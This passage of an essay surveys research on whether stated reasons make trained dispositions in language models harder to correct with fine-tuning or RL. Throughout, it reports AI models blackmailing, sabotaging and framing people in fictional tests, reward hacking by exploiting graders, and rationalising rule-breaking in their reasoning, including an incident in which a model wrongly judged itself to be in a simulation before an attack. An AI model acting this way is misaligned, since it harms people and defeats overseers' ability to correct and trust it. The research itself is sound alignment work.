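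*Load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis*, an essay on training Claude-like models, proposes a mechanism by which reasons could make a disposition harder to remove. A pretrained network has learned features that correspond to kinds of author, such as a nineteenth-century writer or a deceptive one. Each feature affects many outputs. When training rewards one output, it strengthens the features that made that output likely, and their other effects grow too. The essay's main illustration is an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer with outdated names for birds. The model then gave nineteenth-century opinions about the roles of men and women.

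If this mechanism is right, a model trained on bare examples of flattery also picks up something like a motive, because training makes the model more like the kind of author who would write them. An experiment that compares training with and without reasons would then be comparing stated reasons with unstated ones. Anderson and colleagues had the same difficulty, because students who wrote no explanation may still have thought of one.

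Kutasov and colleagues measured how much stated reasons add to the effect of training. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of fictional tests that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did not misbehave. The rate fell only to 15%.

The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt, generated new answers, and deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the earlier ones had simply passed over the chance to misbehave. Training on the new answers lowered the rate to about 3%. The researchers repeated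 some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results. But the datasets may still have differed in the amount of text, and the instruction encouraged honesty and deference as well as reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

Another dataset gives clearer evidence that the training generalises beyond situations like those it contains. In this dataset, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the assistant itself is never tempted to misbehave. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the misbehaviour rate to about 1%. Reaching the same rate with scenarios built like the test took about 85 million tokens. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

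Extended thinking was off in these experiments, so the results all concern reasons inside answers, not reasons in a chain of thought. The experiments also corrected an unwanted disposition that Claude Sonnet 4 already had, and answers containing reasons removed more of it than answers without them. This supports the idea that reasons affect behavior in many situations, but it also means that developers can use reasons to correct a disposition.

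### What corrective examples miss

Claude 4 shows how a disposition can survive in situations that later training doesn't cover. Most of its safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that let a model act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues had found such training sufficient for models used mainly for chat. In the blackmail and sabotage tests, where the model acts through tools, they think it relied on what it had learned about AI systems in pretraining, probably including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour to a character called Claude without replacing the model's older expectations about AIs.

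The argument predicts this pattern, but the study did not vary whether the older material contained reasons. Science fiction often describes why a machine turns on its makers, but there is also a lot of it, and quantity alone might explain why its influence lasted.

The gap was easier to close than the argument suggests. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the harmful requests in their chat training the same but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The tools were never useful for the requests, yet models trained with these additions improved noticeably faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. A correction may therefore spread to a new kind of situation even if the training data resemble it only superficially.

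The effect of later training on a value also seems to depend on the subject matter of that training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested models that had learned compassion for animals through midtraining. After supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness data, their compassion scores were 1.12 standard deviations below those of an untrained base model. After fine-tuning on code, the scores did not differ significantly from the base model's. Because both comparisons are with the base model, they are better evidence that the subject matters than of how much of the added compassion survived.

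*Helpfulness Hurts* attributes the difference to overlap, with fine-tuning disturbing a value more when the network represents the value and the new data similarly. This is a problem for the argument that reasons make a disposition harder to remove. If the idea that criticism is useless links business plans to essays inside the network, frank answers about business plans should overlap with flattery about essays, so training on those answers should reduce the flattery too. Reasons would then make a disposition broader but also easier to correct by training on any one topic.

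Someone who thinks reasons entrench dispositions can reply that a network trained on frank answers about business plans can fit them either by weakening the general idea or by learning an exception for business plans. If thousands of other documents support the general idea, the exception may be the smaller change. The adults in Williams and colleagues' experiment may have done something similar when they saw a single ranking that contradicted their rule. Kutasov and colleagues' narrow training on scenarios like the test seems to have taught an exception of this kind, since it left misbehaviour elsewhere largely in place. Training on their advice data, which explained why some actions were better than others, does not seem to have done so.

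### How surviving reasons could restore the behaviour

RL may leave old reasons in place because it rewards answers, and different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) develop this point in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* by distinguishing what a model does during RL from why it does it. They use "motivations" to mean high-level features of the network that shape its output across many settings, and make no claim about feelings. A model that is nice and one that is deceptively nice can earn identical rewards, so the reward barely distinguishes them.

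Suppose a developer rewards the flattering model for frank answers, and it produces them in two ways. Sometimes its reasoning is that founders need encouragement but this user has asked for a verdict. More rarely, its reasoning is that criticism can improve a plan. In a simple model of RL, the score of option i changes in proportion to

pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the probability of the option, rᵢ its reward, and r̄ the average reward. If the model produces frank answers from the old reasoning 45% of the time, frank answers from the new reasoning 5% of the time and flattery the other 50%, with a reward of 1 for frankness and 0 for flattery, the average reward is 0.5. The push on the old reasoning is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the push on the new reasoning is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

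Training therefore strengthens the old reasoning nine times as fast, although both routes earn the same reward. The model becomes frank when users ask for a verdict, but may go back to flattery when they don't. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls effects like this "rich-get-richer dynamics".

The motive reinforcement thesis has the same implication, since rewarding a frank answer would strengthen whatever motive produced it. Riché and colleagues want to reinforce good motives early, so that these produce good behaviour that RL then rewards. The same cycle could strengthen an unwanted motive. Riché and colleagues list several results that fit their view but call the evidence suggestive, not decisive, because no experiment has cleanly separated the effect of motivations from that of actions.

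*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) gives better evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability without destroying it. The experimenters trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems, one on the same solutions repeatedly and the other on fresh ones. Both solved about 95% of test problems when the experimenters started the reasoning for them. After further training on data that taught no maths, the copy trained on repeated solutions had lost more of its ability. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost ability, so most of it must have survived.

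The two copies performed equally well, but the skill lasted better in the one trained on fresh solutions. Such a difference in durability despite equal performance is what defines entrenchment. If the variety of the solutions caused it, a disposition taught through many differently worded reasons might outlast one taught through repetitive examples. But this was a maths skill. When the skill was an artificial one that the base model lacked, the copy trained on fresh solutions lost the most. The study also supports only part of the claim about return, because the experimenters restored the skill by training it again. A flattering model would have to recover its flattery from leftover reasons, with no new examples of flattery.

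### Why RL may have little to reinforce

RL can reward only the frank answers that the model itself writes, and how much a shortage of them matters depends on the algorithm. In a common form of RL, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the algorithm compares their rewards. Each answer receives an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

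which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. If a grader gives 1 for a frank answer and 0 for a flattering one, and all the answers in a group flatter, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets this out as a formal result and calls groups that all fail the central case, since the model has produced no success from which RL could learn.

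If the model gives a frank answer with probability p, eight independent attempts include at least one frank answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one answer is frank | Chance that a group of eight contains a frank answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

When 10% of a model's answers are frank, more than half of the groups can teach it something, but fewer than one in ten can when only 1% are. A chain of thought could lower the share of frank answers. If it starts by recalling that founders need encouragement, the answer that follows will seldom be frank, and the reward will have few frank answers to strengthen. This is the most specific reason to expect a reasoning-trained model to be harder to correct with RL.

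A low p reflects the disposition's initial strength, though, so slow correction at 1% is not in itself entrenchment. If a model with reasons and a model without them have the same rates on every prompt, the calculation gives the same result for both.

The prediction changes if the models have the same average rate of frank answers but spread them differently across prompts. One model might give frank answers 10% of the time on every prompt. Another might average 10% by giving them 91% of the time on a tenth of the prompts, where its reasons favour frankness, and 1% of the time on the rest. In the first model, 57% of groups contain both frank and flattering answers. In the second, about 12% do, because most groups are either all flattering or, on the favourable prompts, all frank. The second model would therefore learn more slowly from the same number of prompts, even though the two had identical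 test scores. Reasoning that settles each case firmly could produce this pattern. To find out, an experimenter would have to measure how answers vary within each prompt as well as the average rate.

Developers also have several ways around the problem. Training uses many prompts, and with 1,000 of them, even a model that answers frankly 1% of the time would produce about 77 groups with a frank answer. A single frank answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each flattering one gets −0.38, so GRPO strongly reinforces the rare success. A grader that gives partial marks will usually find some difference between eight flattering answers. *NGRPO* (2025) lets the model also learn from groups in which every answer fails. It calculates advantages as if the group contained one more answer with full marks, which gives every real answer a negative advantage. This discourages the flattering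 answers, although it can't show the model what to write instead. The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the model on some frank answers first, so that p is higher when RL begins.

The chance that RL will fail completely is hard to judge in advance. If a developer samples 100 answers and none is frank, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of frank answers is below about 3%. RL would make slow progress at a rate of 2% and almost none at 0.01%, and both rates are consistent with that sample.

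### What has lasted through further training

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of their training survive RL. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning on chat and tool use. The other three first trained on documents about the constitution, then each trained on a different dataset: the same generic data, high-quality chat data about avoiding harm, or chat data in which the model explains its values. All four then went through RL. The versions trained on constitution documents and high-quality chat data kept their advantage, and alignment generally continued to improve during the run.

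The RL tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so they pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. The RL therefore tested whether the gains would survive further training, but not whether correction could remove them. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack (exploit flaws in its grading) if its tasks encouraged that.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a model in the opposite direction. They wrote synthetic conversations meant to call for fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve domains such as medicine and law. These conversations made up 5% of the model's RL data, and the model was rewarded for showing the relevant trait in them. On 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not built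 for this purpose, it did better than a model given the same amount of ordinary RL.

They then fine-tuned both the model and one from before RL to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell on two tests of health answers and three broader tests of alignment. The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

| Test | Fall without the RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
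|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment Questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec Compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The RL reduced the fall by an average of only 0.07 on the health tests, which measured what the fine-tuning was meant to change, but by 0.26 on the other three. Training on the bad advice changed the behaviour it covered in both models, but the effect spread much less to other behaviour in the model with RL. A harmful disposition with the same property would be easy to correct on business plans but hard to correct elsewhere.

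Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that they can't isolate the source of this persistence. The comparison model had no RL, so a large amount of any kind of RL might have had the same effect. The experiment also didn't vary whether the model learned reasons. Some of the traits concern how a model explains itself, but the rewards covered many kinds of good behaviour. The two models may also have started from different scores, which would make the drops in their scores hard to compare.

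The researchers tested resistance to harmful prompts using the better comparison, between models given equal amounts of RL. When the models were told to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score across five health tests fell by 0.251 and the beneficial-trait model's fell by 0.119. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so this result doesn't settle how either model would respond to corrective fine-tuning.

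Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that some training may only bring out a persona, a character the model can adopt, while other training entrenches it. They want good behaviour to persist, but they warn against the "lock-in" of undesired personas.

### Inheritance through reasoning traces

A disposition might also survive by passing from a corrected model to its successor. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument and treats such persistence as a risk because rules written for today's models may suit later ones badly. Developers often run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning from successful attempts, and use it to train the next model. If that reasoning reflects the old model's habits, the next model may learn them even though no one chose to pass them on.

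Training on these traces can pass on a bad disposition even if developers select traces that solve problems and filter out any that show bad behaviour. Forethought supports this with an experiment on reward hacking. Researchers told a model to look for ways to exploit the scoring, then kept only the attempts in which it had not exploited it. They trained another model on the chains of thought from those attempts, without the instruction. The new model still became more inclined to exploit the scoring, probably because the first model had considered doing so in many of the chains of thought.

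In this experiment, the model picked up the tendency from reasoning even though no training example contained the behaviour. This is the best support here for the idea that reasons that remain after filtering can produce a disposition by themselves. But it concerns how a model acquires a disposition, not how it keeps one under correction. Riché and colleagues also note that a model can pick up properties that a filter was meant to remove from its training data, so filtering may miss subtler signals.

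Inheritance would matter if a developer corrected the flattering model's answers but used its old chains of thought about business plans to train the next generation. The flattery could then return in a model that had never been trained on a flattering answer. A developer who knew about the problem could instead generate new chains of thought from the corrected model.

Forethought expects only some behaviour to be sticky in this way. Developers can write training data against a behaviour that is easy to notice and has clear limits, and Forethought thinks this will usually be enough. It expects more difficulty with abstract attitudes and with goals that require a model to act coherently across many settings. By that standard, praise for weak business plans should be fairly easy to remove, while a general readiness to please, which takes different forms in different conversations, could last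 through several generations of models.

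## The case that later training overrides it anyway

Fine-tuning can correct a model without persuading it. In the firefighter study, students who still found their explanation plausible after the debriefing had a reason to keep the belief. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights that produce a model's answers, whether or not the model would endorse the change. A developer can correct a flattering model by training it on enough frank answers to make frankness more likely than flattery, without refuting the idea that criticism is useless. On this view, reasons may help create a disposition but do little to protect it from later training.

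### How hard supervised fine-tuning pushes

The mathematics of supervised fine-tuning gives this view some support, because training pushes hardest toward the answers that a model is least likely to give. The score that a model gives a possible next token is called its logit, z, and the token's probability is e^z divided by the total of e^z over all tokens. For the token that the developer wants, the loss is therefore

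−log p = −z + log(total of e^z over all tokens)

The slope of this loss with respect to z is −(1 − p), so a training step raises the wanted token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.99 when the model gives that token a probability of 1%, and 0.10 when it gives 90%. A strong disposition against the wanted answer makes that answer unlikely, so training pushes harder against the disposition at first.

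To see how much this helps, suppose the model has only two options, a frank answer and a flattering one, and training adjusts their scores directly with learning rate η. Each update raises the frank score by η(1 − p) and lowers the flattering score by the same amount, so the log-odds of frankness rise by 2η(1 − p). Adding up the updates gives the number needed to move from log-odds L₀ to L₁:

(L₁ + e^L₁ − L₀ − e^L₀) / 2η

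The table uses η = 0.05 and a target of 90% frank answers. For comparison, the last column applies the simple RL rule from the previous section, in which the push also depends on how often the model produces the answer.

| Frank answers at the start | Updates with supervised fine-tuning | Updates with RL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 123 | 198 |
| 1% | 158 | 1,215 |
| 0.01% | 204 | about 100,000 |

A model that is frank once in 10,000 answers needs less than twice as many updates with supervised fine-tuning as one that is frank in a fifth of its answers, but about 500 times as many with RL. Real training is messier, because many tokens share the same weights and most developers use optimisers that rescale each update.

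Early progress under supervised fine-tuning can still be hard to see. When the rate starts at 1%, the first supervised update raises it only to about 1.1%, even though the scores are changing at nearly their maximum speed. Someone who tested the model after a few updates could wrongly conclude that the habit is resistant to training.

The loss determines the push on the training examples, but not how far the change spreads. For a small update on a business plan, the score of a frank answer to a poor essay changes by roughly

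Δz′ ≈ η(1 − p)(g · g′)

where g measures how strongly each weight affects the frank answer about the plan, and g′ does the same for the essay. The product g · g′ is large when the same weights matter to both answers and near zero when different weights do. Nothing in the loss sets its size. The push also fades as training succeeds. Once the model is frank about 99% of business plans, the push is down to 0.01, and training could end there with the flattery about essays almost unchanged.

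### The Charter and the Coin

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well a midtrained motivation holds up against a few contrary examples. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews, and gave the clerks one of two motivations. A Charter clerk follows rules that never mention cost. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has completed fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The run then goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, and further rules break ties. A Coin clerk maximises profit by choosing the crew with the lowest total quote.

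The researchers generated manuals, memos, incident reports and other documents about clerks with each motivation. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on one set or the other, making four passes over about 47.5 million tokens, for a total of 190 million. They trained a control copy only on general text. They then gave all the copies the same training in following instructions.

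The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motivations led to the same crew. The answers named the crew without explaining the choice. In tests where the motivations led to different crews, the Charter model chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, so the documents had determined how each model generalized from the same ambiguous examples.

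In another version of the fine-tuning, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motivation.

| Midtraining | Choice measured | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Charter | 90% | 13% |
| General text | Charter | 37% | 5% |
| Coin | Coin | 92% | 46% |
| General text | Coin | 55% | 9% |

Only the Charter model's preference reversed, with 82% of its choices now going to the cheapest crew. The Coin model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's crew, by 46% to 38%, although Baines and colleagues describe the results as a reversal in both directions.

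The paper gives the size of the conflicting data as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens in different places. The examples ran from 300 to 1,200 tokens each, so 164 of them would contain between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. The two larger figures fit that range, and the smallest is just under it. The researchers computed the loss only on the answers, which made up about 2% of each example, so the model was trained to produce only roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Whichever count is right, this small amount of direct instruction had a stronger effect than training on a much larger amount of text.

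The control models allow a test of whether midtraining added any resistance. In the Coin case, the midtrained model and its control each lost 46 percentage points, and their log-odds fell by nearly the same amount (2.60 and 2.51). In the Charter case, the midtrained model lost more than its control on both scales. However, the midtrained Coin model kept half of its original rate, while its control kept only a sixth. Both midtrained models started and ended higher than their controls, and this pattern can't support a claim about entrenchment in either direction.

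The result is clearer for Gemma 3 27B, one of the smaller models. After 190 million tokens of Charter midtraining, it chose the Charter's crew 75% of the time, compared with 43% for its control. With 2% Coin examples, the midtrained model fell to 5% and the control to 10%. The midtrained model started higher and ended lower, so it moved further on any scale, which is the opposite of entrenchment. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and a gap as small as 5 points might not appear in another.

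More midtraining hardly helped. A GLM-4.5-Air model midtrained on a billion tokens about the Charter still fell from 89% to 17%. The conflicting examples also made the Charter models much more likely to abandon the Charter's crew as it became more expensive.

### What the 164 examples had to overcome

These results are weaker evidence against entrenchment than the drop from 90% to 13% suggests. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motivations, so all 164 examples that distinguished between them favoured Coin. A Charter model that gave the cheapest crew a 7% chance would receive a push of 0.93 from each conflicting example, and switching to Coin would not increase its loss on the ambiguous ones. The experiment shows that a midtrained motivation is weak when nothing in later training supports it. It does not test whether the motivation would hold against the same 164 examples if thousands of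 others favoured it.

Baines and colleagues tried a more balanced mixture, in which 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured Coin. This removed most of the effect of midtraining. But equal numbers of contradictory examples train a model to split its choices. If the model chooses the Charter's crew with probability p, its average loss on those examples is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = ½. A model could therefore move toward an even split just because it had learned the examples well.

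Baines and colleagues also mixed the conflicting examples into the training that first taught the assignment task, so the examples weren't correcting an established habit. Before that training, the Charter model chose the Charter's crew only 33% of the time and the cheapest crew 14% of the time, and the researchers couldn't parse many of its answers. The 90% and 13% come from two copies fine-tuned separately, and nobody then trained the 90% copy away from the Charter.

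When every fine-tuning example favoured the Charter, the midtrained model and the control both chose the Charter's crew in 98% of ordinary test cases. Both could then have been trained toward Coin, which would have been a better test because the two models showed nearly the same disposition but only the midtrained one had been trained on text about it. Rates so close to 100% can hide differences in the disposition's strength, so ideally the two models would match at a lower rate.

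Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of reasons. Some of the documents explained the rules, and one included the argument that if clerks could weigh factors outside the Charter, nobody could audit their decisions later. But the researchers did not compare these documents with versions that left the explanations out, and the fine-tuning answers contained no chain of thought.

The researchers compared documents with and without worked examples, using Gemma 3 12B and ambiguous fine-tuning. The control chose the Charter's crew 22% of the time. Midtraining on the usual documents, about half of which worked through a case, raised this to 65%, while documents that only described the practice raised it to 37%. Much of the disposition therefore seems to have come from seeing the rules applied. In a further trial, the fine-tuning answers attributed the assignments to the Charter, which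 changed little. The researchers did not try this with conflicting examples, which could have tested whether a stated reason helps a disposition resist correction.

### RL with and without thinking

The midtrained motivation also had less influence when RL replaced supervised fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues added the weight changes from midtraining to a finished assistant, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They then trained it with RL on ambiguous assignments, in which both motivations earned the same reward.

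When the model answered without a chain of thought, midtraining on the Charter made little difference. The midtrained model chose the Charter's crew about 8 percentage points more often than the control, and both preferred the cheapest crew. The reward can't have caused this preference by itself, since it never favoured the cheapest crew over the Charter's. But the midtrained model already chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's (32% to 26%) before RL, which tends to strengthen whichever rewarded behaviour is already more common.

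Before RL, the midtrained model with a chain of thought followed the Charter moderately more often than the control, and this advantage shrank only slightly after 256 updates. This is weak evidence that thinking protected the motivation, because the run without thinking lasted three times as long, at 768 updates. The chains of thought also show that the model could recall the Charter without following it. It often used the Charter's rules to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

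A similar gap appeared between what the supervised models did and what they said in conversation. Baines and colleagues questioned two Charter versions of GLM-4.5-Air, one fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples and the other with 2% Coin examples. The models knew the Charter's rules about equally well and listed them about equally often when asked how they would choose a crew. They also applied the rules at similar rates to unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses. When asked to choose between following a fairness rule and using a cheaper supplier, they favoured the rule about equally often. But in the assignment task, one followed the Charter 90% of the time and the other 13%, a difference that their answers did not reveal.

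### A belief that did not guide later learning

A reason can restore an old disposition only if it influences what the model does, not just what the model says when asked. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a case in which a model readily gave a reason that did not influence what it learned later.

Models that learn to reward hack often start misbehaving in other ways too. Researchers can prevent this by stating in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect in advance by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses.

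The training appeared to have worked. The model described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile prompts and in debate, and judged its own hacking more kindly than the original model did. The researchers then trained it with RL on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to earn the reward.

After learning to cheat, models trained on the documents behaved worse elsewhere than models not trained on them. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Inoculation prompting on the original model kept scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Before RL began, the documents had already made the model more willing to use blackmail against a planned monitoring system, but the result was similar without that test.

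Documents could steer later learning when they created a new association. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After RL taught this copy to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the RL had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add an association but do not easily override one formed in pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad behaviour in general. They tested one model in one training environment, and they caution that the new and existing associations may differ in several other ways.

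The RL in this experiment rewarded behaviour that the documents described as acceptable, so it did not test whether correction could remove the belief. The result is evidence against the assumption that a model's stated reasons will control how it generalises. It is also evidence against the simple view that later training overrides earlier training, because the older association persisted through 200 million tokens of argument against it. In the trading-ship task, a few direct examples that came after the documents outweighed them, whereas here a much larger body of earlier text did. The amount of training behind a disposition, and how directly that training bears on the behaviour, may matter more than which training came last.

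### Effects that fade without opposition

Midtraining can lose its influence even when later training does not push against it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, describes an experiment on three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Researchers trained the first copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs choose a good action over a bad one, with an explanation of why the AI avoided the bad one. The second copy read documents in which AIs choose the bad action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had reasoning training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with RL on mathematics, coding and questions that require reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

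On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one that had read about good AIs first. The gap was smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly less like the documents. In most of the chat tests, the copy that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. In agent tests, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

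The result weakens the idea that documents with reasons will produce a broad and lasting disposition. But the researchers did not compare them with documents that left the reasons out, and the documents may never have influenced the model's behavior in the agent tests in the first place. OpenAI also notes that using other kinds of documents, using more of them, or introducing them earlier in training might have worked better.

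Baines and colleagues measured this fading more directly. They trained models on documents about Python 4, an imaginary version of the programming language with eight unusual rules, and then fine-tuned them on code that used only four of the rules. When a problem called for one of the other four, GLM-4.5-Air used it in 75% of cases before fine-tuning, 68% after fine-tuning on 256 examples, and 50% after 1,024. Use of these rules fell further in the two smaller models. The rules concern notation rather than values, but their use declined even though no fine-tuning example argued against them or showed a programmer rejecting them.

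Developers seem to meet the same difficulty in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from Anthropic's experience and does not compare training with and without reasons. It supports both sides. If good dispositions are hard to spread, bad ones learned in the same way may be shallow and easy to correct. But corrective fine-tuning is alignment training too, so it may spread just as poorly.

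### Where earlier training still made a difference

Those who expect reasons to entrench a disposition can reply that documents about values make a lasting difference when later training agrees with them. In work published with Anthropic, Li and colleagues found that models given midtraining before fine-tuning misbehaved less than models given fine-tuning alone. This held at every scale they tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, so even a large amount of later training did not remove the benefit. Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that even fictional stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the stories.

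Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later training conflicts with earlier training. They repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on answers with chains of thought that followed a constitution. They then replaced some answers with ones that violated the constitution, and measured misbehaviour in the email-agent scenarios.

| | No opposing answers | 2% opposing answers | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
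|---|---|---|---|---|
| With midtraining | 6% | 31% | 25 | 1.95 |
| Without midtraining | 44% | 65% | 21 | 0.86 |

The midtrained model behaved better in both conditions, so a developer would have good reason to prefer it. But it also changed more, in both percentage points and log-odds. Its advantage when 2% of the answers opposed the constitution therefore came from its better starting point, and there is no sign in the table that it resisted those answers more strongly. With 20% opposing answers, its misbehaviour reached 67%, the same as before any of this training.

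Ambiguity might explain the result with the trading ships, but it can't explain this one, because the other 98% of answers supported the behaviour that the 2% opposed. Those 98% also came with chains of thought, so this is the study's best evidence that a small amount of contrary training can shift a disposition taught with explicit reasoning. But the effect depended on the model. Qwen3-32B changed more gradually and returned to its original level of misbehaviour only when 80% of the answers opposed the constitution. The researchers did not test the same answers without their chains of thought, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoning slowed or sped up the change.

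The evidence that later training overrides earlier dispositions is weaker for behaviour outside the task it trains. The Charter model with 2% Coin examples abandoned the Charter in the assignment task but still favoured fairness rules over cheaper suppliers in conversation. The effect of training on bad medical advice also spread less in the model to which Jagadeesh and colleagues had given RL on beneficial traits. All the conflicting examples in the trading-ship experiment came from the assignment task and gave only answers, without reasoning. Adding a few dozen conflicting examples about suppliers or nurses could show whether the preference for rules survived because it was hard to change or only because nobody had trained against it there.

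## The case that behaviour changes while the reasoning adjusts to fit

A model can change its behaviour without giving up the rule behind it. The trading-ship clerks still favoured fairness rules in conversation after a few examples had shifted their assignments toward the cheapest crew. A third view of correction holds that later training changes the behaviour, and the reasoning changes only as much as it must to fit. On this view, developers should expect the same result from any model that reasons before it answers.

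The flattering model could respond to RL in this way, keeping the idea that founders need encouragement and adding an exception for the founder who asked. Its new chain of thought could be an example of motivated reasoning, which argues toward a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. The term suggests a wish to believe something when applied to people, but for a model it need only describe how the reasoning relates to the answer.

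### Why RL can favour a rationalisation

RL can change a chain of thought that the grader never reads, because it reinforces the reasoning that accompanies high-scoring answers. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses incentives and reaches a similar conclusion, that training for reward can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward does not directly evaluate it.

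The blog post *RL creates split personas* suggests why a model would learn to explain a rule away instead of openly breaking it. A well-behaved model almost never writes that it is about to do something wrong, so RL has almost no such text to reward. The model is more likely to write that the user really wants the shortcut, or that the situation is only a simulation, and these thoughts can lead to the same reward. Stronger character training makes open rule-breaking even rarer, so the post predicts that such training will increase motivated reasoning. The post reports no new experiments, and its author is less confident in this prediction than in the post's overall account.

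The simple RL rule used earlier shows how large the effect could be, because it pushes two routes that earn the same reward in proportion to their starting probabilities. In the table, both models sometimes give a harmful answer, either without justification or after arguing that their rules allow it. The totals of 8% and 1.4% resemble those in the experiment described below, but the split between the two routes is invented.

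| | Harmful, no justification | Harmful, with a rationalisation | Which route gets the larger push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6% | 2% | No justification, by 3 to 1 |
| Model with character training | 0.1% | 1.3% | Rationalisation, by 13 to 1 |

The same reward would thus teach one model to ignore the question of harm and the other to argue its way past it.

*RL creates split personas* also suggests why good behaviour might survive elsewhere. Rewarding a model for cheating on a coding task pushes it toward two lessons: that cheating is fine in general, and that cheating is fine in tasks like this one. Other training tends to cancel the general lesson but leaves part of the narrow one. The model could then cheat on complicated coding tasks while giving sensible answers to questions about cheating.

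The post's main example comes from Anthropic's account of a hacking incident. A model called Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a certain software package on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack. It then concluded that the environment was still a simulation because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates. They were genuine. The model still accepted the rule against attacking real systems in its reasoning, but a false belief about its situation led it to treat the rule as irrelevant. An incident like this can't show that RL caused the reasoning, because that would require comparing models before and after training.

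### A rule that survives in a narrower form

Khursheed and colleagues made that comparison with gpt-oss-20b. Their constitutions contained five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses and favour America. The last two were useful markers because the original model had neither preference. The supervised examples included chains of thought determining which rules applied to a request, which trained the model to consult its rules as well as follow them.

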